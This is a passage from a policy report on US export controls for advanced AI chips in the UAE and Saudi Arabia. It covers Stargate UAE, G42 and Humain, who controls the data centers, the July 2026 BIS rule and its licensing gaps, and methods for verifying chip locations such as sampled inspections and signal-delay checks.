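| Land | Presumably the Emirati state or a state-linked company | G42, as builder of the campus |
| Buildings | G42 and Khazna | Khazna, probably |
| Electricity supply | Emirati utilities | Emirati utilities |
| Chips | G42, probably | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Cloud service | OpenAI and Oracle, probably | OpenAI and Oracle |

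If G42 owns the chips, Stargate UAE presumably counts toward G42's fifth of the reported imports, even though Americans run it. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill 100 megawatts, so the full gigawatt would take about 350,000, or three and a half years of G42's share. Ownership also affects control, because the owner can look for another operator when the contract ends.

It is much less clear who will use the other 4 gigawatts. In September 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were discussing tenancies but none had signed, according to a source quoted in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. Google and Microsoft were the furthest along.

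### Construction by late 2026

Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025, and a satellite image showed both partly built by mid-November. Each is meant to hold 100 megawatts of computing. Epoch AI estimates that together they would have the computing power of about 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

As far as public evidence shows, none of this was running in late November 2026. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, a promotional page, had given the third quarter as the target for the first 200 megawatts. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected in 2026. Epoch AI's entry, updated on November 18, showed no power in use and projected that both buildings would be operating by December 1. That projection could easily be off by several months, because the entry's newest satellite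 image was a year old, from before the war, and a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman had fallen more than a year behind schedule.

Public statements also differ on the initial capacity. The Emirati embassy expects the first 500 megawatts in 2026, while OpenAI promised 200 in *Introducing Stargate UAE*. Middle East AI News gives 250 and notes that officials have also mentioned 300. The 200-megawatt figure matches the two buildings in the satellite image.

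*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah, reported that the companies continued construction through the fighting and took measures to protect their workers at the height of the war. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028, at a cost of about $38 billion including the chips.

### Humain's data centers in Saudi Arabia

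Humain's projects range from a cloud run by Amazon to data centers where Humain owns and operates the Nvidia chips. In November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data center with xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company. If xAI's own staff administer the machines, the project will resemble Amazon's. If xAI only rents computing from Humain, it will use the chips without controlling who else uses them.

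Much less of this exists than Humain has advertised. The company once publicized plans for 600,000 chips over three years. Just Security found that Humain had received at least some Blackwell chips by December 2025 and that some government services were reportedly using them. When Humain executives appeared on a Saudi podcast in May 2026, they described ambitious plans but gave few specifics.

In September 2026 Humain still planned to build more than 6 gigawatts and said it was on schedule, according to Al Eqtisadiah. It was also trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At the cost Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, that would pay for about 66 megawatts, or roughly 1 percent of the plan. A stock market listing might raise more, but Century Financial's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* described the company's plans as still at an early stage.

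### What an American operator controls

The operator decides who may enter the server halls and who holds administrator accounts, which can create users, change settings and read stored files. It can reserve the most powerful accounts for employees in the United States. Technicians still have to replace parts on site, because parts fail constantly in a cluster of this size. If those technicians work for Khazna instead of Oracle, people who answer to the host handle the hardware every day, and the operator has to supervise them closely.

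The operator also installs the software that divides the cluster among customers. Manufacturers usually sign updates to a machine's built-in code with a secret cryptographic key, and the machine rejects any update without a valid signature, which makes it hard for the host to install an altered version. An American company that leaves can also withhold future updates. This hurts the host slowly, because the last version installed keeps working while its security flaws accumulate.

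Access logs record which account signed in, from where, and which machines it used. Investigators can't rely on them much if someone on site can edit them, so a careful operator immediately sends copies abroad. Even a complete log identifies only the account, so the operator still has to find out who was using it.

American jurisdiction gives the operator a reason to comply with the conditions. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US court can order an American cloud provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. BIS can fine the company, and prosecutors can charge executives who live in the United States. They have much less power over an Emirati manager who never travels there. But an American company in Abu Dhabi is also subject to Emirati law, and the two governments may give it contradictory orders.

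As a last resort, the operator can shut the service down from the United States by canceling every login, stopping the control software and destroying the keys that unlock stored data, including model weights. If the operator has encrypted everything properly, the host cannot read the files left behind, but it still has working chips. Engineers with physical access can erase the machines, install freely available software and use them for something else. A shutdown therefore protects OpenAI's models much better than it prevents misuse of the hardware.

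The threat would also be hard to carry out. OpenAI agreed to make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE and to help the country use its tools in health care and government. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects the finished cluster to have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to leading AI models. Cutting all of them off might be a proportionate response to the seizure of the site, but it would be excessive as a response to one suspicious customer.

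OpenAI also has commercial reasons for restraint. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had signed agreements involving the Abu Dhabi government, sovereign investment institutions and energy companies. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI is not an ideal choice to police the host if it hopes to raise money from the host's funds.

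### What the host keeps

Because the campus is on Emirati territory, the police can enter it, detain employees and demand their passwords, regardless of the operating contract. The government can also pressure staff without arresting anyone, because most of the specialists are likely to be foreigners who need residence permits. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers were educated in the country. Keeping the important passwords in the United States helps, because staff at the campus then cannot disclose them.

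The host can also exert pressure through the electricity supply. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Backup generators can keep a data center running through a short outage, but an operator could not run one for long without the Emirati utilities' cooperation. The government would lose money by leaving expensive chips idle, so it would be more likely to threaten to cut the power than to cut it.

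The UAE government can also seize the machines. If G42 already owns them, as at Stargate UAE, there is no foreign owner to expropriate, and G42 could put its own engineers in charge. Taking chips owned by Amazon or Microsoft would be far more drastic and would alarm other investors in the country. In either case, the UAE would get hardware that is useful for several years but hard to repair or replace without American suppliers.

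A treaty could limit some of these powers. G42 has been promoting "digital embassies", data centers where a foreign customer's data stays under that customer's own law. Estonia already keeps backups of government data in Luxembourg under an agreement that bars local authorities from entering the site without Estonia's consent. The United States could ask for similar protection for American-run data centers in Abu Dhabi. Police could still force their way in, but that would breach a treaty between governments rather than start a dispute between companies.

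### If the host orders an operator to admit a barred customer

Suppose an Emirati ministry orders OpenAI and Oracle to rent part of Stargate UAE to a local company that secretly belongs to a Chinese arms manufacturer. The operators find out who owns the company and refuse.

American control works well at this point. The customer needs an account, which only the operators can create. They have a strong legal reason to refuse, because the July rule in the Federal Register left the license requirements for dangerous users in place. They can also report the order to the U.S. government, which might not otherwise learn of it.

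The ministry then threatens to cancel the visas of Oracle's staff and cut off the electricity. Some companies would look for a compromise, such as accepting the customer under another name. Suppose instead the operators refuse and G42 takes over the site. The operators cancel the logins and destroy the keys, so the arms manufacturer never gets OpenAI's models. But within weeks or months, G42's engineers could get the chips running with other software and admit the customer themselves.

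After that, the technical controls no longer have any effect. American export law still formally applies, and G42 would need a license to hand the servers themselves to the customer. BIS could remove G42 from the approved-buyer list and refuse it more chips, and the American companies could bring claims under their contracts. These penalties would hurt G42 badly, which may be enough to deter it, but they would come after the fact and would not end the customer's access to the servers.

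The legal position is weaker if the customer is an ordinary Chinese internet company, because the old license conditions on remote use do not cover G42's new purchases. Unless another US restriction applied, the operators would rely on their own policies and whatever their unpublished contracts provide.

A government that wanted to help a barred customer would probably avoid this confrontation. Since July 2026, the government and G42 have been able to buy chips themselves for data centers with no American operator. A refusal by Oracle protects only the computing that Oracle runs, and the ministry can send the customer to one of these other data centers.

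### The Iranian strikes

Amazon ran its own cloud in the Gulf, with its own software and rules for staff and customers. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two of its data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Its cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

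Control over logins and software did not stop a missile, and the American connection may have made the sites more attractive targets. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. Being near the base may give the cluster better air defenses, but it also places the cluster next to an existing Iranian target.

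Emirati officials have responded by reconsidering the whole campus. Four of Reuters's sources expected a network of data centers around the country instead of a single site. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. For the rest, planners were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also included missile and drone interceptors and might add blast-resistant concrete and more backup power. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review.

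Spreading computing across several sites helps protect it from missiles but complicates American control. An operator with one campus can concentrate its trusted staff there, but with ten sites it needs more people, probably including more local contractors, and has more entrances to guard. Putting American-run machines inside a mountain alongside Emirati military data would also give the host good reasons to restrict who enters. The operator cannot supply its own air defense, so it depends on the Emirati armed forces, and perhaps on American ones, to protect the sites.

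### Turning G42 into a US company

The US government may try to solve the problem of Emirati ownership by making the owner American. Under the July rule, G42 and its affiliate Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply to BIS to stay on the approved-buyer list. The rule does not define "U.S. companies," and the term could mean very different things.

Incorporation would be the easiest test to meet. G42's shareholders could set up a company in Delaware and transfer their shares to it without changing how the business runs. A headquarters test would require more, since senior managers would presumably have to work in the United States. BIS uses the term "U.S.-headquartered" for Amazon, Microsoft and the other American firms on its list, but it chose the vaguer phrase for G42. The reported Emirati promise goes further than either test, since American investors would own most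 of G42. Sheikh Tahnoon might still control the company if the shares he kept carried extra votes or the right to appoint directors. For security purposes, the sensible test is who can dismiss the chief executive and overrule the board.

The stake that G42 was reportedly considering selling grew during 2026. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In early September Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars from outside investors and, two days later, to sell a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary of the second report, *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), G42 could take an American majority shareholder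 or set up a new company in the United States, but it had made no final decision. A G42 representative declined to comment on confidential discussions. G42 had announced no sale by early December.

G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, alongside Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. A majority holder would have much more power than any of them, but how it used that power would depend on who it was. Oracle or Microsoft could put its own managers in charge and bring G42's computers under its own security rules, whereas a group of investment funds might collect dividends and leave the existing managers alone.

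A new American owner would have a more secure position but no permanent right to buy chips, because BIS put the American companies on its list by regulation and can take them off the same way. TNW overstates the benefit when it argues that American ownership is attractive because it turns a license into a property right that needs no renewal.

Real American control would still be a considerable improvement. US courts could demand records from the parent company, and prosecutors could pursue directors living in the United States. An American board could stop G42 from passing technology to China without relying on Microsoft to bring a case in London. It could also refuse to take over Stargate UAE from OpenAI and Oracle, which would make the ministry's plan in the scenario above much harder. The government would then have to seize the site from an American company, though it would still have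 its police and its control over electricity to do so.

Making G42 an American company only on paper could be worse than leaving its status unchanged. The July rule extends the approval of American-headquartered AI companies to their subsidiaries, and lets them receive other sensitive equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, without a license. G42's current approval covers only advanced computing. If BIS accepted a Delaware holding company and moved G42 to the American list, G42's subsidiaries would gain access too. The chips G42 buys would also count as American-owned, although the same people might still control them.

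## Export licenses and the approved-buyer list

American ownership would make someone answerable in a US court for what G42 does with its chips. An export license does the same on a smaller scale without changing who owns the company. The exporter and the foreign buyer accept written conditions, and BIS can punish a breach. The July 2026 rule ended the license requirement for the biggest Emirati buyers, and probably also the conditions on chips they already had.

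### How a license binds a buyer

The exporter applies for the license. For a Gulf data center, the exporter is usually a chip or server maker, or the cloud company that will run the site. The application lists the goods, their value, the companies that will receive and use them, and the purpose. BIS shares it with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each can recommend approval, refusal or extra conditions, so officials whose main concern is military risk have a say in the sale. A department that is overruled can appeal as far as the president.

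BIS writes the conditions into the license itself. No general regulation governs who may enter a data center in Abu Dhabi, for example, but Axios reported in December 2024 that the license for Microsoft's Emirati facility required the company to keep out people from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone working for an organization based in China.

Conditions can also forbid things that the general rules allow, which made them especially important for cloud computing. BIS concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore generally rent chips it could not lawfully buy, unless the license for those chips barred the data center from serving it.

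BIS sometimes requires certifications from applicants before it grants an export license. In January 2026, it published such requirements for sales of certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must certify, with supporting data, that the chips fall below set performance limits and that exporting them will not delay orders from American customers.

License holders may also have to report to BIS, for instance on when the chips arrived and where they are installed. BIS can check these reports and punish false ones, because lying to BIS is a violation even if no chip has moved.

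Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can fine a violator twice the value of the transaction, so a company that broke a condition on a $1 billion shipment could owe $2 billion. Deliberate violations are crimes, with prison terms of up to 20 years. BIS can also ban a company from dealing in American goods. These penalties are a serious threat to Microsoft and Nvidia. They are harder to enforce against G42, but G42 has promised to match what it builds in the UAE with investment in the United States, which would give an American court assets to seize.

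For a foreign buyer, the greater threat is usually that BIS will refuse the next license. The threat works best when each license covers few chips. If each license covered 35,000 chips, G42 would have to apply about three times a year to import its reported annual share of 100,000. Each application would give BIS a chance to ask how G42 was using the previous batch.

### Pre-approved data centers and the Diffusion Rule

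Licensing every shipment is slow, so in 2024 BIS created a program for pre-approved data centers. An operator that passed one thorough review, accepted security measures and regular reporting, and let American officials inspect the site could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The July 2026 list offers approved buyers similar convenience, but BIS published no comparable security obligations with it.

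The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It required licenses worldwide and, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, set baseline security obligations for pre-approved data centers. Eighteen close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, or twice that if their governments signed a security agreement with the United States. Companies with pre-approved status could get many more, but American cloud companies with that status could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing in any one capped country.

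After the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, BIS told its staff not to enforce it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, BIS used part of the rule to keep a license requirement on the UAE. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS interim rule that took effect immediately, formally removed the text on November 19, 2026.

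### Licenses for Microsoft, G42 and Humain

Microsoft got its chips first. It wrote in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. The A100 dates from 2020, and one GB300 has the computing power of many A100s, so the actual number of chips shipped was much smaller than these figures.

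The administration reportedly left G42 out when it approved exports to a limited set of companies that autumn, so G42 had to wait. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. By a rough calculation, each company's allowance equaled about 125,000 H100s. That was two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would ordinarily have allowed a whole country through 2027, and about five times the computing power that Microsoft said its own licenses covered.

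Much less is public about the conditions. The department required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests officials were still working out the details when they announced the approvals. G42 gave slightly more detail, saying that its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance controls, would govern the chips and that the framework had approval under BIS guidelines.

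American law generally keeps licensing information confidential, but it lets the commerce secretary release it when that serves the national interest. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicizing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for Gulf exports. If the requirements had been public, other buyers would have known what to prepare for, and outsiders could have judged whether "rigorous" was a fair description. It would also be much easier now to see what the United States gave up in July.

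### The July 2026 rule

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which goods they can receive without a license. Until July 10, 2026, the UAE was in a middling group, B, and in two restrictive ones, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology. The 2023 chip controls covered the Gulf states because they were in D:4. A new rule then took the UAE out of D:3 and D:4 and put it in A:5, a favored group made up mostly of close American allies. The UAE got this status without belonging to any of the four international export control regimes that have columns in the BIS country group table.

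Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the rule also eased exports of satellites and spacecraft. Exporters can now ship many of these goods under Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which replaces an individual license with standard paperwork, such as certifications, notices and records.

Leaving group D:4 would by itself have opened the UAE to chip exports, so BIS kept a license requirement for advanced chips and exempted only the buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations.

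| Approved buyer | Advanced chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

Approved buyers receive chips "license-free" rather than under STA, and the rule sets no special terms for the purchase. An American company that imports a thermal imaging camera for its data center under STA must therefore meet more formal conditions for the camera than for the data center's chips.

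The list is also less specific than a license. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so their approval is not tied to a particular data center. The American companies' approval extends to all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry covers only the holding company and G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna, G42's data center company, is not listed, so an exporter that names it as the recipient would be taking a legal risk.

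Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary license applications, have no guaranteed role. This weakens scrutiny, because approving a company once can replace years of reviewing its shipments.

BIS expects the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year. In the Federal Register, it estimated the savings at 25 hours of paperwork and $950. Each of those applications would also have given BIS a chance to set conditions.

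#### When G42's approval ends

The approval of G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. Morgan Lewis mistakenly wrote in its briefing that the approval expires 270 days after April 6, which would be January 1, 2028.

It is less clear what would prevent the expiry. The demand that the two companies become American or reapply appears only in BIS's introduction to the rule. The law firm Covington follows the introduction and says the approval expires unless they become American. But the regulation itself makes no exception for companies that do so, and the approval ends automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS". G42 would be wise to get that notice even if it has become American by then. BIS could also grant an extension while the company is still Emirati.

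#### Rules that approval does not override

Approved buyers must still obey Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts particular uses and users wherever they are. It covers weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence work for countries such as China, and companies on the Entity List. Covington adds that exporters need a license if they know a buyer will use the chips to train AI models for such purposes on behalf of Chinese companies.

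"Know" here includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid liability by ignoring obvious warning signs. But a supplier that makes reasonable checks and finds nothing may be blameless even if the chips are misused. A license condition can be stricter, because BIS can require the holder to prevent a result and report on whether it has done so.

### Four shipments

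Suppose an American company wants to send a thousand GB300s to each of four buyers in the UAE in December 2026.

The UAE defense ministry is on the list by name, so the exporter needs no license as long as the ministry receives the chips and is their only user. The approval has no quantity limit or expiry date. If the ministry wants a contractor to receive and run the servers, the exporter needs a license, because BIS excluded government contractors from the approval. The ministry could avoid this by choosing G42, which has its own approval. BIS also lifted some restrictions on supplying Emirati missile and drone programs when it removed the UAE from D:4.

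The exporter can ship to G42 without a license until the approval expires, provided every end user is on the list. Whether a customer who rents the chips counts as an end user is a separate question about cloud computing. G42 would need a license to sell or otherwise transfer the servers to an unapproved Emirati company, or to send them to Saudi Arabia or China.

MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon's state-backed investment fund, is not a government agency, and BIS specifically excluded state-owned corporations. MGX is also not on the approved-buyer list. BIS wrote only that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers. Morgan Lewis points out that the regulation itself does not include this promise, so each shipment still needs approval. BIS could attach to MGX's chips all the conditions it no longer attaches to G42's.

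MGX may not need to import chips itself, though. The exemption depends on who receives and uses the chips, and the rule does not require the purchaser to be on the list. MGX could apparently pay for servers that go to G42 without anyone needing a license.

The November rule makes it unclear whether exporters still need a license to ship the best chips to Emirati buyers like MGX. In July, BIS had amended the regulation to name the UAE for less powerful chips. For the best chips, it relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement and said in introductory comments that it would keep enforcing this in the UAE, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted. In November, BIS abolished the worldwide requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the restored requirements as covering groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the UAE is no longer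 in D:4. BIS presumably meant to keep the Emirati requirement, since it would be absurd to require a license for the weaker chips but not the stronger ones. An exporter should still check the amended wording of section 742.6 before shipping anything to MGX.

An exporter needs a license to sell advanced AI chips to a Chinese-owned firm in Dubai, because American controls follow a company's headquarters and its ultimate parent. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved this restriction into the part of the regulations that BIS later stopped enforcing. Exporters reasonably wondered whether it had lapsed. In guidance on May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that it still applied, because it predated the Diffusion Rule.

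BIS would probably refuse a license for a Chinese-owned buyer outside China. Its January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial for these buyers, even as it introduced case-by-case review for some less powerful chips. As a result, a company in Shanghai may have a better chance of buying certain chips than its subsidiary in Dubai.

The Dubai firm cannot get around this by buying used servers from G42, because a transfer within the UAE also needs a license. But the restriction depends on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a company with an Emirati parent and a Chinese minority shareholder would usually pass. A Chinese investor could therefore gain some influence over a buyer without triggering the restriction.

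### Whether G42's earlier conditions still apply

After the July rule, critics argued that the United States had given up its security conditions along with the license requirement, a point Just Security made about remote use by Chinese customers. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises exporters, told companies in *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) to assess promptly whether they could restructure existing licensed shipments to use a license exception.

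Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, rejected some of the commentary as "inaccurate". Core42 says the UAE's new status will improve security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Al Kaissi has also emphasized the need for a "verified" control regime (U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*).

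The critics are mostly right about the law. An older provision of the export regulations, section 750.7(i), releases exporters and foreign buyers from a license's conditions once they could receive the same goods without a license. G42 reached that point on July 10. Unless BIS made a separate, unpublished agreement, the November 2025 conditions stopped binding G42 that day, even for chips it had already installed. BIS can still punish any earlier breach. The same applies to Microsoft's licenses, since Microsoft is also on the list.

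Al Kaissi may still be right about what happens in practice. G42 built its security framework to win American approval, and the rule allows it to keep that framework. It has a strong reason to do so until at least April, because BIS considers a company's compliance record when deciding who stays on the list. Morgan Lewis expects the controls Emirati companies developed for earlier approvals to shape what Washington asks of others in the region. But G42 could now relax a control without breaking a license condition. BIS would then have to respond by removing the company from the list, a much blunter measure than a fine for a specific breach.

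The text does not allow everyone in the UAE to import advanced chips freely. Most Emirati companies were meant to stay under the license requirement, and Chinese-owned ones certainly did. Neither the list nor BIS's explanation requires an approved chip buyer to maintain particular security measures, report on its chips or admit inspectors, so the text does not support the claim that the old safeguards carried over.

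BIS has since closed one of the gaps. Under the November rule, exporters need a license if they know chips will go to a data center that supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS put this requirement in Part 744, so approval does not override it. Morrison Foerster notes that it also covers a change of use after delivery, so it can apply to the chips G42 already has. Between July 10 and November 19, no equivalent regulation stopped G42 from renting them to an ordinary Chinese company.

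BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. That gives the Emirati government a reason to supervise companies besides G42. But the November rule deals with Chinese customers and does not restore any requirements the licenses set for building security, staff access or routine reporting to BIS.

### Saudi Arabia in December 2026

BIS has announced no similar upgrade for Saudi Arabia, which remains in group D:4. Exporters therefore need a license to send advanced chips to any buyer there, including American companies. The November rule exempted American-based companies from new license requirements in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but not in Saudi Arabia. Amazon can import chips for its own data centers in Abu Dhabi without a license but would ordinarily need one in Riyadh.

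Humain's November 2025 authorization is also still a license with conditions that BIS can enforce, and BIS may soon have a chance to revise them. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October that the 84-megawatt expansion included 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. At Just Security's estimate of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the expansion would take about 29,000 chips. That would use most of Humain's allowance, and the company has already received some chips. Unless the American customer brings chips under its own license, Humain will probably have to apply for more before long.

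Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template if the United States considers similar treatment for other Gulf partners. For Saudi Arabia, BIS could still improve on it by listing only buyers that meet published security standards and agree to inspections. These conditions would be easier to ask for while Humain still needs a license for its next shipment.

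## Checking that chips stay where they were sent

Inspections are one way to check whether a chip is still where the exporter sent it. Sellers also vet buyers beforehand, record serial numbers and confirm delivery, and Nvidia now has software that can report a chip's location. These checks have mattered more for G42 since July 2026, because BIS no longer reviews its purchases one license at a time.

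### From the factory to the rack

Nvidia designs a chip, a contractor in Taiwan makes it, and a server manufacturer builds it into a machine with many other chips. The manufacturer sells the machine to a cloud company, a data center owner or a reseller, who may sell it again.

Before the sale, the exporter compares the buyer, its owners and its address with the government's lists of restricted parties and asks what the chips are for. The buyer's electricity supply is also a useful check, because a company that orders 35,000 Blackwell chips without a building and grid connection for about 100 megawatts probably plans to pass them on.

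Manufacturers give each chip a serial number and record which server it went into and who bought the server. If investigators find the chip in Shenzhen, they can trace it to the last recorded buyer. The records are weakest after the first sale, because Nvidia often sells to the server manufacturer and may not know who ends up with the machine. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that knowing the end users was "a real problem" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

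When the chips arrive, the exporter can ask for import documents, a signed receipt and photographs of the installed racks. These show that the chips reached the buyer, but not that they stayed there. Nvidia says it also checks customer sites after shipment. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026), a New Lines Institute study, cites a Reuters report that American officials have hidden trackers in some shipments. A tracker can reveal that a shipment has been diverted, but it is of little use once someone unpacks the crate and finds the device.

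An on-site inspection can reveal that chips were removed after delivery. The inspector compares the machines in the building with a list of serial numbers. This list should come from the exporter, because a data center that had sold some chips could leave them off its own list.

### How many chips to inspect

At two minutes per chip, one person would need more than 1,100 hours to check the 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department authorized for G42. Checking a random sample of 300 would take ten hours.

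If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, each randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − *f* of being present. The probability that all *n* chips in the sample are present is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The inspector therefore finds at least one gap with this probability:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Missing from 35,000 chips | Chance that a sample of 300 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
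| 350 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 35 (0.1%) | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 | Under 1% | 33,250 |

The formula treats each draw as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the total. The formula is not accurate enough for a single missing chip, so the last row uses an exact count.

Checking a sample of 300 chips is quite a good way to find losses large enough to matter. Nvidia fits 72 chips of this generation into a rack, so 350 chips would fill about five racks and make a useful small cluster. Thirty-five chips would fill about half a rack and do little for a Chinese company training a leading model. Repeated visits also help. If 35 chips stay missing, four separate inspections of 300 chips have about a 70 percent chance of finding that at least one is gone.

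The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the chips at random and that the operator cannot prepare. An operator that knows the inspection date can borrow chips from another building and return them afterwards. A company with several sites could show the same chips at each one unless inspectors visited all the sites at once or checked serial numbers carefully. The Emirati plan to spread the Abu Dhabi campus around the country would make this harder to prevent.

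Inspectors also have to confirm that the chips are genuine. In a case brought in March 2026, Justice Department prosecutors alleged that smugglers had set out dummy servers for auditors to inspect. Reading the serial number from the running chip is more reliable than reading a label on the casing.

Checking whole racks would save time, but it is a poor way to detect chips that were removed a rack at a time. Four racks contain 288 chips, almost as many as the random sample, but if the 350 missing chips came from five complete racks, a random choice of four racks would include one of those five only about 4 percent of the time. An inspector can, however, notice five empty spaces by walking through the hall, and should do so before taking the sample.

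A slot may be empty because technicians sent a failed chip away for repair, rather than because someone stole it. If 1 percent of chips were away for repair on a given day, a sample of 300 would contain about three such slots. The inspector would need the repair records and confirmation from the manufacturer that the chips had arrived.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that is running and connected to a network can help prove its location. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret cryptographic key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip time limits how far it can be from the server.

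Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay.

China's western border is more than 2,300 kilometers from Abu Dhabi. A chip at that distance would need at least 23 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi over fiber. Radio and laser links are about 50% faster, but a reply would still take more than 15 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is not in China. Relaying the message through a computer in the UAE would not help a smuggler, since the chip in China would still have to sign it and send it back.

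A smuggler could cheat by extracting the chip's key and answering from a nearby computer, though extracting the key should be very difficult if the chip is well designed. Moving the server would be easier if the host controlled it, so the company or government running the check has to be sure where its server is.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the network may be congested or the operator may be adding delay. The server should repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since congestion can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. If the chip doesn't reply at all, it may be broken, disconnected or diverted to China, and someone has to check in person.

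Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, said this method could identify which country a chip is in. It works better for large countries than for the Gulf. The area within 1,000 kilometers of Abu Dhabi includes Riyadh and much of southern Iran. The Iranian mainland is only about 240 kilometers away, so a server in Abu Dhabi could rule out Iran only if the chip replied within about 2 milliseconds. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further, but might still not distinguish G42's data center from a nearby army base.

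The test also doesn't show who owns the chip or who is using it remotely. G42 could sell a server to another company in Abu Dhabi without changing the result.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It uses signal delay and data from the servers to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and can also monitor the chips' health and check their integrity cryptographically. That gives data center operators an ordinary business reason to install it.

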